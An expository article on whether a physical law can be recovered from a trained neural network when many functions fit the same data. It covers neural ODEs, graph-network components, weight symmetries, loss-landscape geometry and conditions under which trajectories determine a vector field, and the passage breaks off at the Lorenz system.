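# Can a physical law be read off a trained neural network when many functions fit the same data?

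## What it means to read a law off a trained network

Scientists describe a changing system by its state, such as the positions and velocities of planets or the sizes of two animal populations, and by a rule for how fast that state changes. The rule is a function that takes any state and returns the rate of change there. Mathematicians call it a vector field because it can be drawn as an arrow at every point in the space of possible states. It is the right-hand side of the system's differential equation and, for most purposes, the system's law.

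People have usually found vector fields by thinking about mechanisms and then testing their ideas against measurements. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate vector fields from data. A neural network is a function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. If a trained network predicts a system well, whether one can recover the system's law by examining its weights depends on how many other networks, and how many other laws, would have fitted the same data equally well.

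### How a network learns dynamics

The textbook Lotka–Volterra model of x prey and y predators is

dx/dt = αx − βxy,  dy/dt = δxy − γy.

In a predator-prey model, prey breed at rate α and die when they meet predators, while predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off at rate γ. Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, simulated this system and trained a network of about 67,000 weights on the simulated trajectories. Their baseline version was not given the equations. It takes the two population sizes and estimates how fast each is changing. A numerical solver then uses these estimates to move forward in small time steps from a known initial state, producing a predicted trajectory.

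The loss measures prediction error, here as the average squared distance between predicted and true states over the sampled times. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The result is a learned vector field, and the whole setup is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.

One can also train the network without the solver by fitting it directly to estimated rates of change. Each estimate is the difference between consecutive measured states divided by the time between them. Hu, Cui and Yang (2025), in *Learning interpretable network dynamics via universal neural symbolic regression*, trained their networks this way and found that it took less computation and was more stable. It is riskier with noisy measurements because dividing by a short interval magnifies the errors.

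### Predicting a system and knowing its law

The predator–prey network does well on its training trajectories but goes wrong from new starting points. True Lotka–Volterra populations cycle forever on closed loops, while the learned ones spiral, and some become negative. Yang and colleagues argue that no single trajectory error score can show whether a model has recovered the true vector field, so they also check long forecasts and the drift of a quantity that the true system conserves.

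The distinction is much older than neural networks. Kepler could predict the planets' positions precisely from the geometry of ellipses. Newton's laws implied those ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not solve. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to frame its test of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that predicted orbits well without learning Newton's force law. *Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology* (2020) describes a starker case, in which an algorithm first infers who is connected to whom and then forecasts from those connections. Its forecasts were accurate even though the inferred connections bore no resemblance to the true ones.

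*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) separates mechanistic interpretation, which explains how a network's elementary operations produce its answer, from functional interpretation, which describes the whole map from input to output. Reading a law off a network is mostly functional interpretation. The researcher writes down a formula for all or part of the vector field and claims both that the formula matches the network and that the network matches the world. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the network matches the world. Checking the formula against the network is easy, because the researcher can run the network on any input.

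### The equation for dynamics on a graph

Much of the work on this question concerns systems of many similar objects joined by links: towns connected by travel, genes that regulate one another, neurons. Mathematicians call the web of links a graph, which helps to keep it apart from the neural network. A general equation for such systems is

dxᵢ/dt = L(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the state of object i. The function L gives the change the object would undergo on its own, and the function Q gives the effect of one neighbour j on object i. The coefficient Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two are linked and 0 otherwise, so only neighbours contribute to the sum.

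In a standard model of an epidemic, xᵢ is the infected share of town i. The self-term is L = −Bxᵢ, because the infected recover at rate B. The interaction is Q = R(1 − xᵢ)xⱼ, because infection needs healthy people in town i and infected people in a neighbouring town j. Two diseases with different values of R have the same functional form, meaning that the output depends on the inputs in the same way apart from the constants. A gene-regulation model in which the neighbour's influence levels off at high xⱼ has a different functional form. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin (2024), in *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics*, write five systems in terms of L and Q, from heat diffusion to protein chemistry. Since L and Q do not depend on the graph, the same law can apply to a graph of any size.

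A graph neural network has a matching design. It computes a message for each pair of linked objects, sums the messages that arrive at each object, and uses the sum to update that object. The message corresponds to Q and the list of links corresponds to A. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin add a separate small network for L. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, go further and split the interaction into two factors, one that depends only on xᵢ and one that depends only on xⱼ. Their model therefore consists of three small networks with 25,542 weights in total, and every object uses the same three.

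Each of these small networks is a component, a part with its own inputs and outputs that is meant to stand for one part of the law. Reading a law off a network is plausible only because of components. Nobody can make much sense of 25,542 weights, but each component in Laber and colleagues' model takes one number and returns one number, so one can plot it as a curve and try to identify the function.

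### Three ambiguities

Even when the loss is as low as it will go, there are three ways the answer might not be unique, and some matter much more than others.

Different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. If the neurons use the tanh function, so does flipping the sign of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A single layer of 64 such neurons therefore has 64! × 2⁶⁴ equivalent settings, more than 10¹⁰⁸. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reviews these symmetries, along with theorems showing that, under known conditions, tanh networks have no others. Researchers therefore can't expect to find the gravitational constant stored in a particular weight, but they can still study the function, which is the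 same for all these settings.

Different components can give the same total. Laber and colleagues note that the factorisation of the interaction in their model is "of course not unique", since one could double one factor and halve the other, but this only rescales the curves. The problem is worse for heat flow on a ring, where every object has exactly two neighbours. The usual law has L = 0 and Q = B(xⱼ − xᵢ), so heat passes between neighbours in proportion to their difference in temperature. If L = −2Bxᵢ and Q = Bxⱼ instead, each object cools by itself and receives warmth from its neighbours regardless of its own temperature. The physical explanation and the plots of both components are different, but the total on the ring is identical, so no measurement of temperatures there could favour either version. If one object had a third neighbour, the two versions would give different totals, because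 the first would subtract 3Bxᵢ and the second would still subtract 2Bxᵢ.

Different functions can agree on the data and disagree everywhere else. For example, if two quantities x and y start out equal, they shrink together and stay equal under the law dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y, and they do exactly the same under the law dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = −x. But if they start at x = 1 and y = 0, x decays to zero under the first law and grows without limit under the second. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) treats the general case for linear systems, where all systems consistent with an experiment must agree on the part of the state space that the experiment made visible but can differ arbitrarily outside it. An algorithm returns one of these systems, often without indicating that others fit the data.

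Even the right architecture does not remove this last ambiguity. Laber and colleagues built their model to match the equations that generated the data, which they describe as a best case. They trained it on graphs of 64 objects and ran it on graphs of up to 8,192. On graphs where a few objects had far more neighbours than the rest, the error grew with graph size for most of the systems. They explain that in several of these systems, the states of well-connected objects climb to values the training data never covered. The model still settled to a stable resting state, but often a different one from the true system's.

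These all differ from writing one law in two ways. The saturating influence x/(1 + x) equals 1 − 1/(1 + x) for every positive x, and R(1 − xᵢ)xⱼ equals Rxⱼ − Rxᵢxⱼ. In each pair, the formulas look different and a reader might find one more suggestive, but they are the same function, so no experiment is needed to choose between them.

### What universal approximation guarantees

People sometimes defend the optimistic view by appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik, among others, proved around 1990. Take any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε > 0, however small. Then there is a neural network g with

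|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

So a network can fit any reasonable vector field as closely as one likes over the range of the data. The theorem does not give a way to find the weights, though in practice training often finds good ones. A more serious limitation is that a close fit over that range tells us almost nothing about the functional form. Between distances r = 1 and r = 1.2, the exponential e^(−1.82(r − 1)) stays within one per cent of the inverse-square law 1/r². A network that fitted either function to within one per cent over that range could be mistaken for a fit to the other. At r = 3, however, the exponential is less than a quarter of the inverse-square value.

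The theorem also does not constrain g outside K. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) reports that some networks tend to continue in a straight line there, while others blow up. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin trained ten networks on 50 samples of cos 2x between −2 and 2, and the ten disagreed more and more once the input left that interval. Newer theorems drop the restriction to bounded regions, and *Weighted universal approximation of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* (2026) proves one that also covers derivatives. But these theorems show only that a network close to the true function everywhere exists, not that training on a bounded set of data will find it.

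Inductive bias, then, determines what a network does where there are no data. It is whatever makes a learning method select some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Vafa and colleagues motivate the idea with the no-free-lunch theorem: if any function could have generated the data, no learning method beats another on average, so a method can be good only for some collection of functions. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin give a small demonstration with two interacting proteins whose equations stay the same when the proteins are swapped. A plain network fitted the vector field only where it had data, while a graph neural network with the exchange symmetry built in still fitted it well past the edge of the data.

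### Three answers

Researchers who know all this still disagree about whether laws can come out of networks, and their positions fall roughly into three.

The optimists hold that one can extract formulas from trained networks, and they have examples. Their main tool is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. Unlike ordinary regression, it does not assume a functional form beforehand (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Earlier researchers used it to recover force laws from graph networks. Hu and colleagues train one component for L and one for Q, run symbolic regression on each, and report better recovery than rival methods on six simulated systems from biology, ecology and neuroscience. *Predicting Dynamics of Ultra-Large Complex Systems by Inferring Governing Equations* (2026) reports similar success with SIGN, a method that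 infers the self-term and the coupling from time series, then solves the inferred equations to make forecasts.

More cautious researchers accept such results but credit the structure that people put in. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin find that networks generalise beyond their data only when they conform to basic assumptions about the dynamics. They also doubt that every system has a short formula in familiar functions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for transformers in *From Kepler to Newton*, where a few simple constraints determined whether the model fitted curves or represented forces. Hu and colleagues' own experiments support this view better than the optimistic one. When they applied the same search program after training, their separated components yielded the right functional form on all six systems, while a more general graph neural network struggled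 on three.

The sceptics reply that a component's formula, however neat, is not evidence about the world until someone has ruled out the alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several incompatible explanations of how a single network produced the same behaviour passed the field's own tests. For dynamics, *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) points out that researchers report how well new methods reconstruct trajectories but rarely how far they identify the underlying law. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) proposes addressing identifiability at the design stage, by choosing among architectures according to whether the data constrain their weights.

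The optimists and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to, because they have different situations in mind. Most of the successful extractions come from simulations, where the researchers wrote the true equation and could check the result against it. Hu and colleagues also apply their method to the global spread of epidemics and the movement of pedestrians, where nobody has a true equation to check against.

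## How networks with the same loss can differ in weights, in components and away from the data

When researchers have no true equation to check an extracted law against, they have to work out which other networks would have fitted the data equally well. These networks can differ in their weights, in their components or in what they predict away from the data.

### Counting equivalent weights

Take a network with one input x, three tanh neurons and one output:

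f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂) + a₃ tanh(w₃x + b₃) + s.

Reordering the three terms gives 3! = 6 settings of the ten weights that compute the same function, and flipping the signs of a, w and b in any term multiplies that by 2³ = 8, for 48 in all. In a deeper network, the counts for the layers multiply. Even a small network with one input, one output and three hidden layers of ten neurons has 251 weights, and about 5 × 10²⁸ settings of them compute the same function.

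Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, if a tanh layer has no redundant neurons, the only other weights and biases that compute the same function come from reordering its neurons or flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. A neuron is redundant if its output is constant because its incoming weights are all zero, if it contributes nothing because its outgoing weights are all zero, or if it could be merged with another neuron because their incoming weights and biases match up to sign. Charles Fefferman later proved a version for deep networks with fully connected layers and nonzero biases, and *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) removed those two requirements.

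Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that the two networks need only agree on some open region, however small, for this to hold. This is because tanh is analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series, and two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

The theorem alone does not rule out networks that match on the data and differ elsewhere, because it requires exact agreement at infinitely many points and any dataset is finite. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, reduce the requirement to finitely many points. For tanh networks of a fixed shape with P weights, exact values at almost any 2P + 1 points determine the function everywhere, provided the values come from a network of that shape.

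Their theorem for noisy values gives a weaker guarantee. If the measurements are off by at most ε and the fitted network misses them by at most η, the error over the whole region of interest is at most (ε + η)/δ. The constant δ is positive, but it depends on the sampled points and the range of weights allowed, and it can be very small. If δ were a millionth, the bound would allow measurement errors of 0.001 to put the recovered function off by 1,000. The uniqueness result still holds, but it offers little protection when the data are noisy.

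### Why global minima form continuous sets

A global minimum is a setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible training loss. The equivalent settings described so far are separate points, but they form continuous sets when the network has at least one more neuron than it needs.

Suppose three neurons are enough to fit the target exactly and the network has four. If the fourth has outgoing weight a₄ = 0, then w₄ and b₄ can take any values, which gives a plane of global minima. If the fourth neuron instead has the same incoming weight and bias as neuron 1, only the sum a₁ + a₄ matters, which gives a line. Because the plane and the line meet, we can start with a₄ = 0, change w₄ and b₄ until they match neuron 1, and then shift the outgoing weight from neuron 1 to neuron 4, keeping the sum fixed. Neuron 4 then replaces neuron 1, which becomes the spare. By repeating this, we can put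 the neurons in any order without the loss ever rising.

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved the general result that adding one neuron to each layer of a network of the smallest sufficient size joins its global minima into a single connected set, provided those minima are isolated and differ only in the order of the neurons. When a network goes from three neurons to four, the set consists of 60 flat pieces. In 24 of them one neuron has no outgoing weight, and in the other 36 two neurons share their incoming weights. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) describes the same change, from n! isolated minima to infinitely many, for shallow ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative inputs with zero.

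Farrugia-Roberts (2023) showed in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* that if half of a tanh network's neurons are enough to compute its function, any two weight settings that compute that function are connected by a path of at most seven straight segments, along which the function stays the same. Settings with redundant neurons are a vanishing fraction of all possible settings, but training doesn't pick settings at random. Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour redundant ones because they are equivalent to simpler networks.

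None of this matters much for someone trying to read off a law, since every point on these sets computes the same function. Having more weights than data points is more serious. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with n weights fitted to d data points, where n > d. An exact fit must satisfy one equation for each data point, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the space of weights. The set of exact fits is then a smooth surface of dimension n − d. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) notes that with b outputs instead of one, the dimension is n − bd.

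The result requires a smooth activation function and may require changing the data by an arbitrarily small amount. It doesn't guarantee that an exact fit exists, but Cooper proved that one does for a class of smooth, ReLU-like activations when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are data points.

At a typical point on this surface, the loss curves upwards in d directions and is flat, to second order, in the other n − d. Grohs and Trödler proved that in a tanh network without redundant neurons, every direction in weight space changes the function at some input. Unlike the changes to the spare neuron, a move along the surface therefore changes the function. It can't do so at the data points, so it must do so at other inputs. Cooper's surface therefore contains a continuum of different functions, all with zero loss.

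Mathematicians know less about whether this larger set is connected. Şimşek and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is connected for some overparameterised ReLU-type networks, and 2018 experiments in which separately trained networks could be joined by paths along which the loss hardly rose. Bioli and colleagues studied a related set, the functions that tanh networks with n non-redundant neurons can compute. This set is connected unless the networks have one input and one output, as a self-term L does when each object's state is a single number. With one input and one output, the set splits into n + 1 separate pieces, according to how many neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of the same sign.

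Many component models are trained on far more data points than they have weights, so Cooper's count doesn't apply to them. In one set of experiments, Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin trained a model with about 3,000 weights on 5,000 states of a system of 100 objects, which gives 500,000 rates of change. But even unlimited data of this kind may not determine the components.

### How components trade terms

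Heat flow on a ring allowed two accounts of the same rates, and so does a ring whose objects also leak. In one account, each object leaks at rate 1 and exchanges something with its two neighbours until they are level:

L = −xᵢ,  Q = xⱼ − xᵢ  (leak plus diffusion).

In the other, each object decays three times as fast, and its neighbours push it up however high it already is:

L = −3xᵢ,  Q = xⱼ  (decay plus excitation).

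Summing over the two neighbours gives the same equation in both cases:

dxᵢ/dt = −3xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁.

The two accounts give different predictions only if the ring is changed, so data on one object with a different number of neighbours would be enough to decide between them. If an object's links are cut, after one unit of time it is at 37 per cent of its starting value under leak plus diffusion and 5 per cent under decay plus excitation. If it instead gains a third neighbour, the terms in its own state become −4xᵢ under leak plus diffusion but stay at −3xᵢ under decay plus excitation.

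To find every trade of this kind, suppose that two pairs of functions give the same rates for all states of a graph. Write ΔL and ΔQ for the differences between them. Then for every object i,

ΔL(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ΔQ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 0.

If the state of a single neighbour changes and everything else stays fixed, only one term in the sum can change. The total has to stay at zero, so ΔQ can't depend on xⱼ and must be some function g(xᵢ) of the object's own state. For an object with k neighbours, the equation then reduces to ΔL(xᵢ) = −k g(xᵢ). In the ring example, g(x) = x and k = 2.

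L is the same function for every object, so if some objects have k neighbours and others have a different number k′, then k g(x) = k′ g(x), and so g = 0. The trade is possible only when every object has the same number of neighbours, as on a ring, on a regular grid that wraps around at the edges, or in a group where every object interacts with every other.

In practice, this argument is a little too optimistic. It shows that g(x) = 0 at values of x shared by objects with different numbers of neighbours, but it doesn't show this for other values. If well-connected objects always have high values and poorly connected ones low values, the data may contain no value common to both groups, and the trade is possible again. The argument also assumes that each neighbour's state can vary independently, which may not hold in a recorded trajectory, even a perfect one. Finally, if 99 objects have two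 neighbours and one has three, the choice between leak plus diffusion and decay plus excitation depends on noisy measurements of a single object.

Changing the graph is a good test of the split between L and Q, because a wrong split produces an error of (kᵢ − k) g(xᵢ), which grows with the change in the number of neighbours. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin trained on random graphs with about 10 neighbours per object and tested on graphs with about 60. The average error for heat flow fell from 0.80 per cent in training to 0.72 per cent on the denser graphs, and for the epidemic model it rose from 0.29 to 0.87 per cent. A sizeable misplaced g would have raised the errors far more. The rule leads one to expect this result, because the objects in their training graphs had varying numbers of neighbours.

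Restricting the form of Q narrows the possible trades between Q and L but may not remove them. If Q has to be a single product q₁(xᵢ)q₂(xⱼ) and q₂ is not constant, adding g(xᵢ) leaves it a product only if g is a multiple of q₁. One can still add a constant c to q₂ and subtract k c q₁ from L. The usual interaction for heat flow, xⱼ − xᵢ, is not a single product. But when every object has k neighbours, one can move −k xᵢ into L and leave Q = xⱼ, which is a single product. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin note that heat diffusion factorises only when all objects have the same number of neighbours. A model with a single product would therefore fit heat flow on a ring perfectly but get the physics wrong. Their model adds up many products, so it can also represent the usual law.

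On every graph, their design still allows a constant to be shifted between the neighbour network and the self network without changing the total. This is because the neighbour network adds a constant after summing over the neighbours, and the self network has its own constant. Their protein model has a steady inflow F = 0.5 in its self-term, and the trained self network could contain all of it or none. Comparisons between the learned curve and the true one therefore have to allow for a vertical shift.

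The same thing happens outside graphs. Gonzalez (2026), in *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery*, models an oscillator as

ẍ + f₁(ẋ) + f₂(x) = F(t),

where ẋ is velocity, ẍ is acceleration, F is a known external force, and small networks learn the friction f₁ and the stiffness f₂. Position and velocity can vary independently, so the two functions can exchange nothing except a constant. Gonzalez also considers requiring the friction to be an odd function of velocity. That forces f₁(0) = 0 and fixes the constant, though only if the real friction is symmetric. Gonzalez warns more generally that a learned term can make up for errors elsewhere in a model, which becomes a serious problem when researchers write some of the terms by hand.

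### Energies that leave the motion unchanged

Energies allow more freedom than forces, because only their derivatives affect the motion. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a network to represent the total energy of a group of particles as a sum over particles and pairs:

H = Σᵢ H_self(i) + Σᵢⱼ H_pair(i, j).

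Each particle's position q and momentum p then follow Hamilton's equations, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. The researchers had simulated the particles, so they knew that the self-term should be the kinetic energy, p²/2m for a particle of mass m, and that the pair term should be the potential energy of the force between two particles.

But the pair term can include self-energy, by the same rule as in the ring. In these simulations every particle acts on every other, so each particle in a group of four has three partners. Moving all of a particle's kinetic energy out of the self-term and putting a third of it into each of its three interactions would leave the total H and every trajectory unchanged, but the pair function would no longer be a potential energy. Cranmer and colleagues addressed this by penalizing the size of the pair function during training, which is a sensible convention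 but not evidence about the particles. Training one model on groups of four and groups of eight together would give evidence, because the same shift would require putting a third of the kinetic energy into each interaction in groups of four and a seventh in groups of eight.

More particles would not help with offsets. For charged particles, symbolic regression on the learned pair function gave

H_pair ≈ 0.0019 q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂,

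where q₁ and q₂ are now the charges, each +1 or −1, and r is the distance between them. Only the term with r in it has any effect on the motion. The charges never change, so the rest of the formula has no derivative with respect to position or momentum, and the network was free to learn any values for it. These idle terms aren't small. At r = 1 the constant −0.0112 is about six times the size of the term that produces the force.

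Because the learned pair function included offsets, Cranmer and colleagues could not check it by fitting it to a rescaled version of the true potential. They needed the whole formula to see which part depended on distance. Another way to check it would be to differentiate the learned energy and compare forces, because differentiation removes the offsets.

### Away from the data

One can at least list the alternatives for a network's components, but not for its behaviour away from the data. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin's cos 2x experiment shows this with small networks. Each of the ten tanh networks had 251 weights, started from its own random values and was trained on its own random selection of 40 samples, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The ten curves agree closely between −2 and 2 and spread apart outside that range.

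This is unsurprising given Cooper's count, by which the exact fits of a 251-weight network to 40 samples form a surface of at least 211 dimensions. Grohs and Trödler's guarantee of a unique function requires 503 noiseless samples and a target that is itself a network of this shape. A cosine doesn't meet the second condition, because cos 2x keeps oscillating as x grows, while the output of each network approaches a constant as tanh levels off.

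So all ten networks are wrong far enough from the data, and would be wrong even if they agreed. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin base a significance test on the disagreement among networks, but they warn that a set of networks can agree closely on a very wrong prediction. The experiment is also limited as evidence that many functions fit the same data, because the networks differed in their samples as well as their starting weights, and one can't say how much of the spread came from each.

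In another of their experiments, the spread came from the design of the network. They trained several graph neural networks on heat flow among 10 objects, with states between 0 and 1. They then tested them on states between 0.5 and 1.5, and on a new graph of 120 objects. The average errors for their own model and for two standard designs were:

| Network | Weights | Training data | New states | New graph |
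|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, with separate self and neighbour terms | 242 | 3.7% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| ResGatedGraphConv | 7,711 | 3.0% | 16.9% | 24.3% |
| ChebConv | 18,421 | 3.2% | 12.9% | 56.8% |

The standard designs fit the training data slightly better. Someone who chose by training error would have picked the ResGatedGraphConv network, which was wrong by about a quarter on the new graph.

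### Which minimum training selects

*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes that most global minima of an overparameterised network do not generalise well, and calls it a fundamental enigma that training finds ones that do. Part of the answer is that training starts from some initial weights and follows the loss downhill, so it is more likely to reach some minima than others.

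A model with two weights shows how the starting weights can affect predictions away from the data. Let f(u, v) = w₁u + w₂v, and suppose the only measurement is f(1, 1) = 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its minima form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so each training step changes both by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and predicts f(1, 0) = 1. Training that starts from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5) and predicts f(1, 0) = 2.5. Both results fit the measurement exactly, and their predictions differ only because training started from different weights.

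Real networks are not linear in their weights, but the starting point still affects training and in some cases determines whether it reaches a global minimum. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starts to imitate a network with four hidden neurons. Only some of the runs with five neurons reached zero loss, while runs with 45 neurons consistently did.

Training also systematically favors functions that vary slowly. Suppose someone measures cos 2x at every multiple of 0.1. The function cos((2 + 20π)x), which oscillates about 32 times as fast, has the same values at all those points. A network trained on them in the usual way will almost always produce a curve close to the slow one. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias in 2019, and it is also called low-frequency bias.

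The usual explanation treats the network's output as nearly linear in its weights, which is a good approximation for very wide networks. The error on the training data can then be split into patterns that shrink independently, each in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the pattern's decay rate. Slowly varying patterns tend to have large values of λ and rapidly varying ones small values. If λ is 1 for a slowly varying pattern and 0.01 for a rapidly varying one, then by t = 5 training has removed over 99 per cent of the first error and about 5 per cent of the second. A network that stops training at that point has fitted the broad shape of the data but is missing most of the rapid variation.

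This helps when the true law is smooth and the measurements are noisy, because much of the noise varies rapidly from one sample to the next. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin suggest that it may explain part of their success outside the training range, since low frequencies dominate the functions they chose to study. If so, that success depends partly on their choice of systems.

Other laws are not smooth. One of Gonzalez's test cases is stick–slip friction, where the force jumps as an object starts to slide, and one of Cranmer and colleagues' simulated forces drops to zero when two particles come closer than a set distance. Low-frequency bias makes a network less likely to learn the true law in these cases, because it favours a gradual change over a jump.

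Whether a function counts as slow also depends on how the researcher writes the inputs. The inverse-square law is very steep near r = 0 if the input is r, but it is the gentle curve u² if the input is u = 1/r. Both describe the same physics, but a network trained on r will tend to fill the gaps in the data differently from one trained on u.

Even for a smooth law in sensible coordinates, the preference for slow variation often can't distinguish the law from its alternatives. The exponential that can be mistaken for an inverse-square law between r = 1 and r = 1.2 is as smooth there as the law itself. On the ring, xⱼ − xᵢ (diffusion) and xⱼ (excitation) are both linear, so the preference gives little reason to choose diffusion over excitation.

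## When trajectories determine the law and when they do not

Better data might distinguish between two laws when a preference for smooth functions can't. The best possible data would be a recording of every state that a system passes through, without noise or gaps, which would also give the exact rate of change at each state. The limits of such a recording are the same whether we fit it with a network, a formula or anything else.

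### Two laws for one circle

A mass on a frictionless spring, with position x and velocity y in suitable units, obeys

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x.

From the state (1, 0) it goes round the unit circle x² + y² = 1 forever, taking 2π units of time for each lap. Now add a term to each equation:

dx/dt = y − x(x² + y² − 1),  dy/dt = −x − y(x² + y² − 1).

On the circle the brackets are zero, so the two laws give the same rates at every recorded state. No recording of this motion, however long or precise, could distinguish them.

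Away from the unit circle, the two laws describe different kinds of system. At (2, 0), dx/dt is 0 under the first law and −6 under the second. From that point, the frictionless oscillator of the first law would go round a circle of radius 2 and keep its extra energy. Under the second law, the state moves back towards the unit circle and is 1.05 from the origin after one unit of time. A pendulum clock similarly returns to its usual swing after a knock.

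Many other laws also fit the recording. If we reverse the signs of the added terms, the circle repels nearby states, and a state at (2, 0) goes to infinity in about 0.14 units of time. If we instead multiply the right-hand sides of both original equations by x² + y², every trajectory is still a circle, but states go around the larger ones in less time. A physicist might have good reasons to reject some of these laws, but those reasons would have to come from outside the recording.

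### Sets of uniqueness

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Well-Definedness of Physical Law Learning*, reduced the general problem to one about zeros. If two functions F and G both fit the recorded rates, then F − G is zero at every visited state. Conversely, if some function H is zero at every visited state but not everywhere, then F + H fits exactly as well as F. So, in any class of functions closed under addition and subtraction, the recording determines the law if and only if the zero function is the only one in the class that is zero at every visited state. Such a set of states is called a set of uniqueness for the class.

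The proof takes two lines, but the result is very useful because the law itself drops out. All that matters is which states the system visited and which functions one is willing to consider. Scholl and colleagues worked out the condition for several classes, and the circle passes only the first:

| Laws under consideration | Condition on the visited states | Is the unit circle enough? |
|---|---|---|
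| Linear | No linear function vanishes on all of them | Yes |
| Polynomial | No polynomial vanishes on all of them | No |
| Analytic | No analytic function vanishes on all of them | No |
| Continuous | They come arbitrarily close to every state | No |

A linear function ax + by is zero all round the circle only if a = b = 0, so someone who knows that the law is linear can recover the oscillator from a single lap, or even any short arc. This no longer works if quadratic terms are allowed, because x² + y² − 1 is zero all round the circle. Allowing still more functions doesn't always make the law harder to recover. Scholl and colleagues proved that the condition for recovering a polynomial law stays the same when roots and ratios of polynomials are also allowed, and that the condition for a continuous law is not relaxed by requiring the law to be smooth.

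The same reduction covers partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. The Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water waves is

∂u/∂t = 6u ∂u/∂x − ∂³u/∂x³.

One of its solutions is a solitary wave that travels at a constant speed c without changing shape. Any such wave also satisfies the much simpler equation ∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x, so a program that searches for the shortest formula would return that equation instead of the true one. A recording of two solitary waves with different speeds would rule out the simpler equation, since no single value of c could fit both.

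### Laws that are only assumed to be continuous

In *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) applied this reduction to whole vector fields. They call a system discoverable in a class of functions if one or finitely many of its trajectories determine its vector field uniquely within that class.

They found that, for continuous functions, a system is discoverable from one trajectory if and only if it is topologically transitive, which means that some trajectory leads from any region of the state space, however small, to any other. By a theorem that George Birkhoff published in 1922, this is equivalent to having one trajectory that eventually comes arbitrarily close to every state. The trajectory has to come that close because, if it stays out of some small ball, adding to the law a bump that is zero outside the ball gives a different law that fits just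 as well. A ReLU network of modest size can represent such a bump.

Recording more trajectories helps only if the state space divides into finitely many pieces, each filled by a single trajectory. The frictionless oscillator's state space divides into infinitely many circles, so no finite number of recordings is enough.

Few real systems meet this condition. When a system has friction, its trajectories usually settle onto an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach, and then leave almost all of the state space unvisited. Showing that the trajectories of such a system determine its law requires more assumptions about the law.

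### Analytic laws and the Lorenz system

Analytic functions are a natural next choice, since most textbook laws are analytic. They include no such bumps, because two analytic functions that agree on even a small region agree everywhere. But they do include x² + y² − 1, which is zero only on the unit circle.

Shumaylov and colleagues prove that this problem affects every system with two or more variables whose trajectory is a closed loop, because some nonzero analytic function always vanishes on the loop. For several loops, multiplying together the functions that vanish on each gives a nonzero analytic function that vanishes on all of them. So no finite number of recorded predator–prey cycles determines the Lotka–Volterra law in this class.

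A trajectory that never closes can determine the law. In a space of d dimensions, the zeros of a nonzero analytic function form a set of dimension at most d − 1, such as a curve in the plane or a surface in ordinary space. If a trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of a set of dimension greater than d − 1, no such function can vanish on the trajectory, and the law is unique. Dimension here means Hausdorff dimension, which agrees with the usual dimension for curves and surfaces but can be fractional for more intricate sets.

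Chaotic systems often have attractors of this intricate kind. A system is chaotic on its attractor if trajectories that start close together there come apart and if one trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the attractor. The best-known example is Edward Lorenz's simplified model of convection from 1963:
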